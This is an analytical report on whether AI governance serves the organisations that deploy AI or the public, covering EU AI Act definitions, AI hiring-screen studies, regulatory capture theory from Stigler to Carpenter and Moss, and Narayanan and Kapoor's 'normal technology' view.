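# Does AI governance serve the organisations that deploy AI or the public, and is that a coherent distinction?

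## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

AI governance is the field of research and policy that deals with the rules, norms and organisations around artificial intelligence, rather than the engineering of the systems. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the field a practical aim, which is to make it more likely that those who build and use advanced AI have what they need to do so "for the benefit of humanity". That includes the right motives and outlook, enough time and money, relevant skills, and a suitable organisation behind them.

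Everything on that list belongs to the people who build or use AI. The benefit is meant for a far larger group, most of whom have no say in how a company or a ministry runs its systems. The definition leaves open how often helping builders and users also benefits everybody else. Suppose a government pays to train hospital managers in the use of diagnostic AI, or caps a bank's liability for its chatbot's mistakes. Both measures improve the conditions under which an organisation uses AI. Do they serve the hospital and the bank, the public, or both, and can anyone tell the difference? This question has no established debate under its own name. Authors address it indirectly, under headings such as alignment, externalities or regulatory capture (an industry's steering of regulation toward its own interest).

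Dafoe's reasons for the definition tend to favour the public. He contrasts governance with AI safety, by which he means the technical questions of how AI is built, and he treats AI's catastrophic risks as harms to people other than those responsible for them. But he motivates the field with a scenario in which a single laboratory expects to reach superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months if it pushes hard, and many of his questions are about what advice to give such a laboratory.

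In *AI Governance*, an essay on how research in the field could have an impact, Dafoe (2020) makes the choice of whom to help depend on how AI is expected to develop. If one developer may soon build a system far more capable than any human, the priority is to help the developers most likely to build it have the best culture, safety expertise and infrastructure. If the danger is spread more widely and includes structural risk (harm that arises from interactions among many actors, with no one clearly at fault), society's wider institutions matter more. So two people with the same concern for humanity could disagree about whether to spend their time helping AI companies.

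The essay defines AI governance broadly, as concerning how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. In an online exchange, one participant objected that this sounded like the whole problem of AI risk, and guessed that "governance" might just mean everything non-technical about that problem. The respondent welcomed the guess, conceded that negative definitions are unsatisfying, and offered a definition in two parts. The descriptive part covers the institutions that shape the incentives and behaviour of developers and users, and the normative part covers how people ought to handle the transition. The objector still doubted that any positive definition would cover the same body of work.

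Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022) also gives the term a descriptive and a normative sense. Descriptively, governance means whatever steers the building and use of AI, including laws, policies, norms and institutions. Normatively, it means the hope that these lead to good decisions, which he describes as effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. An organisation buying an AI system would readily accept "effective" as a goal, but "inclusive" and "legitimate" are mostly things that people outside the organisation would ask for.

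### Who counts as a deployer

The word "deployer" has a legal meaning and a looser one that AI safety researchers use, and the two bring different organisations to mind.

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as any person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. A hospital, a tax office or a shop with a chatbot can be a deployer. The Act calls the developer a "provider". The Commission's *Recital 13* page, which explains the term "deployer", adds that use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer". The Act's definition of AI literacy, as it stood in May 2026, also mentions affected persons alongside providers and deployers. The Act therefore distinguishes the organisation from the people its system affects, but it does not state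 whether their interests conflict.

When AI safety researchers discuss organisations that deploy AI, they often mean the company that built the model and now uses it in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, uses the term "internal deployment" for a developer making a model or system available only inside the company, whether to help the legal department or to design the next model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo notes that this usage is generally broader than the Act's definition of a deployer, and that it remains an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment at all. He thinks it could, unless the company develops and deploys the system solely for scientific research and development. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk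 from internal use of their models. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point to three US federal bills from 2024 whose definitions of a deployer include an entity that operates AI for itself. One of the bills also makes clear that the same entity can be both developer and deployer.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer explain in *Global AI Governance* that a deployer can also become a provider under the AI Act by putting its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifying such a system, or using a general-purpose AI for a high-risk activity such as recruitment. An employer that builds a CV filter on top of a commercial chatbot may therefore take on a provider's duties without having trained a model.

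In the plain sense, a deployer is any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, including an AI company running its own model. Deployers differ in whom they put at risk. A hospital's errors mainly harm its patients. If an AI company lost control of a system that was helping to build its successor, the harm could reach people who had never dealt with the company. "Affected people" and "the public" are nearly the same group in that situation, but very different groups in the hospital's case.

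### An employer that screens applicants

An employer might use AI to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, and gives hiring as an example of a decision where it may be difficult to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

The employer probably gains from using AI to interview candidates. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. In the cleaner experiment, 1,108 candidates had already done the interview, and chance decided whether the recruiter judging them saw the report or only the résumé and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing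 which candidates had been chosen using the report. Of those who had, 46% passed, against 29% of the others. The other experiment added the interview to a live hiring process with 34,493 applications and found a gap of 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the gap could fairly easily be chance. Two of the four authors have positions at micro1, and nobody measured how well the people hired did the job. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is much less certain, and the researchers regard their figures as an upper end because they studied junior technical roles.

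Some applicants benefit along with the employer. Recruiters who saw the report picked people with weaker résumé scores and stronger skills as the AI assessed them, which helps capable candidates with thin CVs. Other applicants lose out: about three quarters of those invited did not complete the interview, and the 1,108 who did spent between 550 and 740 hours on it in total, for four advertised positions. Aka and colleagues conclude that AI interviews shift the burden of screening "from firms to applicants". They also cite another trial, with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which a compulsory AI-evaluated interview cut the share who continued by about 53% and particularly deterred women and the most qualified applicants.

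An applicant can also lose for reasons unrelated to merit. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied the increasingly common case where the applicant writes the cover letter with one language model and the employer screens it with another. The screening models consistently preferred the output of some writing models to that of others, regardless of the candidate's qualifications. They favoured their own output and marked down letters from locally hosted models. This hurts applicants who picked the wrong tool, and presumably also employers, who turn away good people over their choice of software. The screening models differed greatly in how much of this bias they introduced, so an employer who knew about the problem could reduce it.

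The software vendor, rival employers, and taxpayers who support those who stay out of work also belong to the public, although they never applied and the system never scored them.

### Institutions, externalities and levels of analysis

Institutions, which include more than agencies and courts, are often what might change the employer's behaviour. In *Institutions*, North (1991) defined them as the constraints that people devise to structure political, economic and social life, both formal ones such as laws and property rights and informal ones such as customs and codes of conduct. Dafoe's handbook chapter draws on North but also counts organisations and regulatory bodies. A workable definition for AI is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, together with the bodies that apply them. Discrimination law and its tribunals are an institution, and so is a settled custom among recruiters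 that a person reads every rejection before it goes out. A one-off training course is not an institution, though a requirement to take a course every year would be.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, use a slightly narrower definition, in which the other person has neither agreed nor received compensation. One of their examples is a system that evaluates job applicants and discriminates unfairly. The employer counts the recruiter hours it saves but has much less reason to count the wages that a wrongly rejected applicant goes without. Institutions can "internalise" such a cost by making the deciding party bear it, for instance through a fine, a tax or a right to sue. Korinek and Balwit add that the goal is rarely zero externalities, because a system that displaces some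 jobs may still create enough value to be worth having. Externalities can also be beneficial. For example, an employer that published an honest audit of its screening tool would help applicants and rival firms elsewhere but capture little of that benefit itself.

The level of analysis is the unit whose interests one examines, which may be an organisation, a sector, a society or the world. Korinek and Balwit illustrate why it matters with two large companies that compete in AI. When one improves its system and takes market share, its shareholders, workers and suppliers gain and its rival loses. This may be acceptable for society as a whole, because its norms permit competition that benefits consumers. Whether the rival's loss counts against the system therefore depends on the unit chosen. Hacker and colleagues analyse whole countries, which they sort into a handful of "developer states" and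 a large majority of "deployer states" that mostly apply models from abroad. On this scheme, "deployer" can describe both a German employer and most of the countries around it.

### Two meanings of serving the public

Korinek and Balwit also draw the closest published distinction to the one between serving deployers and serving the public. An AI system has "direct alignment" when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, and "social alignment" when it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a résumé screener, wants it free of racial bias, and leaves race out of the data. The system discriminates anyway because it picks up correlates of race such as names and addresses. They class this as a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Better skills and tools would have helped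 both Ted and the applicants who were discriminated against. An employer who cared less about bias would need some other incentive to prevent it. Korinek and Balwit apply these terms to AI systems. Applying them to governance proposals, by asking whose goals a training scheme or a liability rule advances, is an extension they do not make themselves.

"Taking everyone into account" can mean at least two things. One is raising total welfare, which economists write as a sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where each u is one person's wellbeing and everyone has equal weight. If wellbeing rises in proportion to consumption, maximising W amounts to maximising economic efficiency, regardless of who gets what. The other is protecting the people affected, so that a deployer may not impose certain losses on them even if total welfare rises.

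The two standards can give different answers. Suppose a screening tool saves an employer €60,000 a year but wrongly rejects 40 applicants, costing each of them €1,000. The net gain is €20,000, so the tool serves the public on the first standard even if nobody compensates the applicants. It does not meet the second standard until the employer corrects the errors, pays for them, or gives the applicants a way to have the decision reviewed. Korinek and Balwit discuss two alternatives to adding up gains and losses. A Rawlsian welfare function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by how the worst-off member of society fares, and that person need not be a job applicant. Rights-based approaches give people defined entitlements and leave other matters open. They are closer to what protecting affected people usually means in law.

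Some disputes that seem to set deployers against the public are therefore disputes between two ideas of the public interest. The European Commission says its AI measures guarantee safety and fundamental rights and also strengthen uptake, investment and innovation. More uptake benefits deployers and may well raise total welfare, but an applicant rejected by a faulty filter could accept all of that and still have a grievance.

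The public may also lack a settled view to serve. Majority voting among three options can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that methods of combining individual preferences generally face this difficulty unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit respond by relying on choices about which people broadly agree, such as saving lives, and accept that larger groups agree on fewer of them. What the public wants from hiring software is therefore clear on some points, such as no racial discrimination, and probably undefined on others, such as how many wrong rejections a faster process is worth.

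### Three tests of coherence

None of these authors offers a test of whether the distinction between serving deployers and serving the public is coherent, so this report reconstructs the three below. In the third, "strategist" means anyone who chooses which governance work to do or fund.

1. Can one state the two aims separately, without defining either through the other?
2. Would someone pursuing one aim ever choose a different institution from someone pursuing the other?
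3. Can a strategist tell in advance which aim a proposal serves?

If the aim of serving the organisations that deploy AI cannot be stated separately from the aim of serving the public, the distinction is confused. If the two aims can be stated separately but always lead to the same choice of institution, the distinction is merely verbal. If people can apply it only in hindsight, it might interest historians but would not help anyone decide what to work on.

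For a private employer, the aim of filling posts with good people at low cost is easy to distinguish from the aim of treating applicants fairly. The distinction is harder to draw for a public employment office, whose mandate is to serve the public. The two aims can also lead to different institutions. A rule requiring vendors to disclose the biases Pagan and colleagues found would suit both employers and applicants, whereas a right for every rejected applicant to have a person review the decision would help applicants at the employer's expense, and many employers would oppose it. It can be hard to predict whom a rule will serve. A law that requires a yearly bias audit of screening software might get the software fixed, or it might give the employer a certificate to use as a defence in court. It is not always possible to tell which from the text of the law, because the outcome depends largely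 on who picks the auditor, who reads the result and what happens to an employer that fails.

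## The view that deployers' interests and the public's come apart

Someone has to decide who audits an employer's screening software and what happens if it fails. People who think that deployers and the public want different things usually expect the deployers to get their way in such decisions. No single author makes the whole argument, but one can assemble it from several:

1. An organisation that uses AI keeps most of the gains, as lower costs or higher sales.
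2. Some of the harms fall on people outside the organisation, who receive no compensation.
3. Deployers are few and organised. The people their systems affect are many and scattered, and often don't know that a system has affected them.
4. Institutions that officials shape together with deployers therefore drift toward what deployers want, even when the harm to others exceeds the gain.

The argument only requires each deployer to have much more at stake than each affected person, so it can hold even if a firm with strong competitors has to pass some of its savings on to customers. Suppose a screening tool saves an employer €60,000 a year and wrongly rejects 100 applicants, who lose €1,000 each. Banning the tool would leave the employer and applicants combined €40,000 better off, yet the employer would find it worth spending up to €60,000 to stop the ban. If one applicant could raise the chance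 of a ban by one percentage point by spending €200 on a trip to testify, the trip would be worth €1,000 to the applicants as a group (1% of €100,000) but only €10 to the applicant making it, who would probably stay at home.

This is the collective action problem that the economist Mancur Olson described. George Stigler built a theory of regulation on Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, an article from Georgetown's law school, adds that industry's efforts often go unchallenged even when the public as a whole has a large interest in the outcome.

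### Stigler's theory and its limits

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the state's power to coerce makes the state useful to any industry that can influence it. An industry might ask for money, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

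One of Stigler's examples is the quota on oil imports. By his figures, it cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The official reason for the quota was national defence. Stigler answered that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, and that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

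His statistical evidence is less one-sided than his conclusion. He examined the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold back a new competitor. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The railways got some of what they wanted, but so did the farmers, and the quality of the roads, which mattered to everyone, also seems to have affected the limits.

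Later writers have defended a weaker version of Stigler's claim. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the compliance costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. AI audits could easily work the same way, since a fixed fee is a greater burden for a small software vendor than for Google. An audit requirement that improved safety would then serve both the public and the largest firms while disadvantaging smaller ones.

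### What it takes to show capture

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it became the usual name for what he described. He advised researchers to deduce a law's true purpose from who gains and who loses. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss think this is far too easy. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

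Carpenter and Moss speak of capture only where the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
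- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Few accusations of capture meet this standard. Capture theorists often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the popular demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted. They consider the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest to proven. Stigler wrote that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938, but Carpenter and Moss question the evidence that the industry brought this about.

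They admit that requiring intent may cause researchers to miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. That trade-off is reasonable for a historian deciding whether to blame an industry, but less suitable for deciding whom a rule serves. If officials write a hiring rule after talking only to employers, because only employers answer their emails, the rule may hurt applicants just as much as if a trade association had schemed for it. The four-step argument also predicts this kind of drift, so it could be right even if capture in the strict sense were rare.

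Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a rule, but the public still gains from having it. For example, employers might lobby to turn a yearly bias audit into one every three years. If the audits still caught some faulty software at a reasonable cost, this would be weak capture, and abolishing them would make applicants worse off. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and complain that Stigler's followers treat any capture as a reason to deregulate. In the book's conclusion, they add that the old view that incumbents inevitably buy their regulator fits poorly with health, safety and environmental rules, which have made single-industry regulators much less common. Much AI regulation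 also covers many industries, because hospitals, banks and shops all use the technology.

The hardest requirement to meet is an account of the public interest. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor who discussed capture on a panel covered by The Regulatory Review, avoids it by asking whether agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. This is easier to check, but it would count a rule as captured even if job applicants wanted it as much as employers did. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. An agency that departs from the statute to please an industry would then be captured. This is practical where a good statute exists, but it cannot detect influence on the statute itself, and much of the lobbying over AI is aimed at statutes.

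### Evidence from AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do. They use the term only when industry influence leads to bad policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked each expert about the proper goals of regulation and what industry wanted, then showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

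| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, set priorities and default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote research that suits them | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
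| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay standards bodies or regulators | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with comments | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The full list of 15 channels also includes the revolving door between government and industry, public relations, personal networks, shared group identity, and influence over private auditors, standards bodies and the media. Many of the experts thought that influence over the media was happening. Wei and colleagues counted how many experts considered each channel important, which is weaker evidence than measuring what the channel achieved. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Even so, these experts worried much more about companies shaping what policymakers think than about companies paying or threatening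 them.

Other figures that Wei and colleagues collected support the claim that industry is better organised. In 2023, industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

Even so, most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. They also disagreed about which goals a captured policy would fail to serve. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that regulation should prevent harm, but across all the interviews they named 14 distinct goals, including innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. A company that opposes a strict rule in the name of innovation is therefore appealing to a goal that some independent experts also consider a public good. One can suspect the company's motives,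 but showing that the outcome is bad for the public takes a separate argument, and people disagree about whose goals should take priority.

The interviews are also nearly three years old. One expert said that AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation against competitors, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

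A larger and more recent project has a different weakness. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Colleagues had picked out 25 of the articles in a discussion forum, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the handpicked articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the choice of articles greatly affected the results. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 articles they had no mechanism in common until they discussed it. The mechanisms include "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a company can do without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Their catalogue of tactics is useful, but it cannot meet Carpenter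 and Moss's standard because it does not show whether policy changed or whether the public lost by it.

### Whom the captured rules would favour

Critics disagree about what captured AI rules would look like. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. By contrast, *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in *AI & Society*, defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". It argues that AI safety rules offer enormous scope for this because they could entrench the largest companies and shut out smaller developers. It also criticises existing proposals for reducing the risk.

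The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The name comes from a story in which Baptists campaign on moral grounds for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers quietly support the ban because it brings them customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory allows that the advocates are sincere, so it cannot show that they are wrong. The ban might be good or bad for a town regardless of what the bootleggers earn from it.

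People can call a strict rule captured because it keeps out small rivals, and a lax rule captured because it spares large companies. Either description may be true of a particular rule. But if the word can fit any rule, calling a rule captured doesn't establish what the rule should have been.

Nearly all of this literature concerns developers, who do not always want what other deployers want. One of the experts feared that companies would get requirements moved from those who build general-purpose models to those who deploy them. Another complained that developers deny responsibility for how police and armed forces use their models, so that regulators look elsewhere. A hospital or an employer would lose if requirements shifted to deployers, because it would carry the legal duties for a model that it had not built and could not inspect. Deployers and patients might well be on the same side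 in that dispute. The four-step argument works best for an AI company that runs its own models, while for other deployers it matters which industry has the officials' attention.

### Whether a public mission changes the company

If a company's interests differ from the public's, one remedy is to make public benefit part of the company's purpose. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they exist to benefit humanity, but they have different legal structures. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a rough comparison of the three. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation, a legal form that combines profit with a stated social purpose. Anthropic is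 also a public benefit corporation, with a "long-term benefit trust".

Lévesque concludes that the companies all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their structure. She attributes this to the cost of building and running AI, which forces them to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite its large revenue. Her explanation is plausible, and it would apply even to a company whose founders sincerely believed in its mission.

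Three companies are too few to show that legal structure makes no difference. They compete for the same investors, engineers and customers, so they might behave alike even if structure mattered a good deal in less competitive markets. We would also need to know how often each company gave up revenue for its mission, and whether an ordinary corporation would have done the same. When safety and profit favour the same decision, the company's behaviour doesn't show which one motivated it. Still, the comparison shifts the burden of proof to those who want to rely on a company's mission as a safeguard. They should be able to name an occasion when the company gave up something substantial for that mission.

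Several writers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, conclude that companies should not supervise themselves. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* describes a "race to the bottom" in which, without enforceable standards for everyone, some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the consequences of unsafe products. A company that wants to be careful then risks losing business to one that is not. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues for outside rules that make AI laboratories consider the public interest in their decisions. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the president's accord with AI companies lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Beier and MacCarthy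 (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want legislation that gives civil society, users and affected people a part in the process.

The journalist Timothy Noah (2026) similarly argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the United States needs regulation but should not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) go furthest, arguing in *AI Policy for Whom?* that AI governance must confront capitalist interests instead of accommodating them. They propose an openly anti-capitalist policy built on redistribution and democratic control of technological infrastructure. They think better-drafted rules would not be enough, because the conflict comes from who owns the systems.

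### The defenders' reply

Defenders of industry's role argue that the alternatives are worse or out of reach. They rarely claim that companies and the public want the same things. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, calls self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures". *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that a self-regulatory model could pass Congress, where it expects Republican opposition and industry lobbying to block anything like California's Senate Bill 1047. That bill originally proposed a state division with the power to set and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry opposed it, and legislators changed it dramatically. CEPA's proposal may be good advice, but it concedes most of the four-step argument, because if lobbying is why stronger oversight cannot pass, then self-regulation is what the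 organised side was willing to accept.

A better defence is that regulators need what companies know. In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) defends close ties between agencies and the industries they supervise. Wei and colleagues worry about capture, but they also say that some industry participation is inevitable, and desirable because it gives officials technical expertise and knowledge of what companies are doing. If nobody who had built or used hiring software helped write a law on it, the law would probably be bad for applicants too. Companies can also change how they behave. Cihon, Schuett and Baum, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, survey how nine types of actors inside and outside companies can push corporate governance toward the public interest, and find that they often achieve most by working together.

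Expertise and influence are hard to separate because they tend to come from the same people. One of the experts, a former congressional staffer, recalled a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments and civil society build their own technical capacity, with funding from outside industry, so that they can distinguish useful information from points that serve a company's interests.

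## The view that good conditions for deployment are a public interest

The argument that deployers' interests conflict with the public's depends on deployers keeping their savings and leaving some of the harm to other people. That describes an employer with a CV filter reasonably well, but not a public hospital, because it has no shareholders and the money it saves goes to other patients or back to taxpayers. Private companies also need workable laws and safe products, much as their customers do. Such points support the view that separating deployers from the public misleads more than it helps. The combined view is a reconstruction, because the people who make these points were mostly writing about other questions.

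### Deployers that act for the public

Hospitals, schools, courts and benefit offices exist to serve people outside the organisation. If a school district buys a poor grading tool because nobody there knew what to ask the vendor, pupils get the wrong grades. Teaching the district to choose tools well helps those pupils, so it would be odd to call that taking the deployer's side.

One proposal is that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, should make closing this deployer gap a priority. Its author, a former technology consultant, thinks AI governance has concentrated on the companies that build advanced AI and the regulators that constrain them, and has neglected the organisations that use AI. The author recalls many meetings in which large organisations bought tools with only the vendor's marketing to guide them.

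Lawyers can already tell a hospital whether it may use an AI triage tool, and engineers can tell it whether the tool works reliably. The proposed guidance would help the hospital decide whether it should use the tool at all, given its mission. Staff would find out whether the patients in the training data resemble their own, who may overrule the tool, how much the vendor has disclosed, and what a patient can do after a misdiagnosis. AI safety researchers would write the checklists with people from each sector. The author also hopes to influence developers, who would have a commercial reason to offer transparency and human oversight if thousands of buyers insisted on them.

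This strategy is aimed openly at deployers, yet nearly everything on the hospital's list concerns patients. The phrase "work for deployers" therefore describes who receives the help, but not necessarily who benefits from it. However, managers who would rather not know the answers can skip questions on the checklist, for example when an honest answer would delay a purchase that the board has already announced. The claim that almost nobody else provides such guidance also rests largely on one person's experience.

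A deployer with a public mandate still has to decide which part of the public comes first. A benefits office that uses software to detect fraud saves taxpayers money but may cut off honest claimants by mistake. Public bodies sometimes harm the people they serve, as when New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. Claimants also can't switch to another benefits office the way job applicants can try another employer. That is a reason for more outside control over public deployers than over private ones, however good the public deployers' intentions.

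### Benefits that depend on use

A diagnostic model helps patients only if hospitals use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general theory of AI around this point. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting those products adopted, and they think that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people use it. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little gain in efficiency for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines.

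If that is right, rules that make adoption easier can serve everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose legal status in the United States was unclear until the aviation regulator set rules in 2016. The number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. They also want governments to pay for AI training and open data, because private companies tend to spend too little on things that everyone can use. On this view, caution can also harm people. For example, people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare rules, partly because governments have been slow to offer anything better.

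The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats an unused system as safe. It shows that the public cannot benefit from AI unless it is deployed, but it does not show that more deployment brings more benefit. Social media companies have deployed recommendation algorithms to billions of people, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed to align those companies' revenue with what benefits society.

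"Normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's title means that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, however much it changes the economy. They also think safety is largely decided at the point of use. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so the better defences are spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. Deployers and developers are likewise responsible for preventing accidents, and in many cases they have enough commercial reason to do so. Where they don't, regulation has to supply the incentive. The steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries all went through races to the bottom, which in their account ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety.

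Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety caused the difference in success. But their comparison covers only four companies, including Tesla, and Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator revoked its licence. The story is therefore better evidence that the state can make safety profitable than that safety is profitable without regulation. The incentive to be safe also depends on everyone being able to see a crash and know whose car it was. Harm from a social media feed or a hiring filter is much harder to trace, and a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason.

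Other parts of the essay count against the idea that the interests of deployers and the public generally align. Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality, surveillance and worse working conditions to matter more than AI catastrophes, and they say these risks come from "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". That is close to the premise of the opposing view. If safety depends on deployers, their behaviour deserves attention, but it doesn't follow that they will behave well.

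Deployers also cannot manage every risk on their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that deployers assess and reduce the risks of particular uses and leave systemic risks to others. Society's ability to absorb shocks from AI benefits everyone, so no single deployer has much reason to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that governments have been reluctant to pay for it too.

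The theory is weakest for an AI company that uses its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any system to prove itself on minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. A hospital might proceed like that, but a company that uses its newest model to design the next one starts with a major task, and outsiders may not know about it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and accept that a sufficiently powerful deployer could do enormous damage before the market punished it. They were also writing in April 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

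### Predictable law and costs that deployers bear

Deployers and the public might also share an interest in law. One writer on AI risk takes this idea far, treating the risk mainly as a problem of poor institutions. The writer expects AI systems to manage much of the world within decades, and thinks attempts to hold them back mostly postpone that. The writer also thinks people who worry about the transition overlook incentives and laws when they picture it, as they tend to, as a race between AI capabilities and safety research or a coup by AI systems with bad values. On the writer's view, how much companies invest in making AI safe depends on what they gain from it, and a coup would probably have people and AI systems on both sides.

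Good institutions, in this account, are flexible enough to adapt without collapsing. The law is consistent and clear, so people can plan far ahead and trust the parties they deal with. The parties to a transaction bear most of its costs and receive most of its benefits. The account's warning example is late Qing China, whose rigid institutions delayed industrialisation and left the country open to foreign domination. One reader replied that the idea sounded reasonable in the abstract but would probably appeal less once someone spelled out the mechanisms. Another pointed out that monitoring AI systems and detecting their deception would still take a lot of engineering, however good the institutions.

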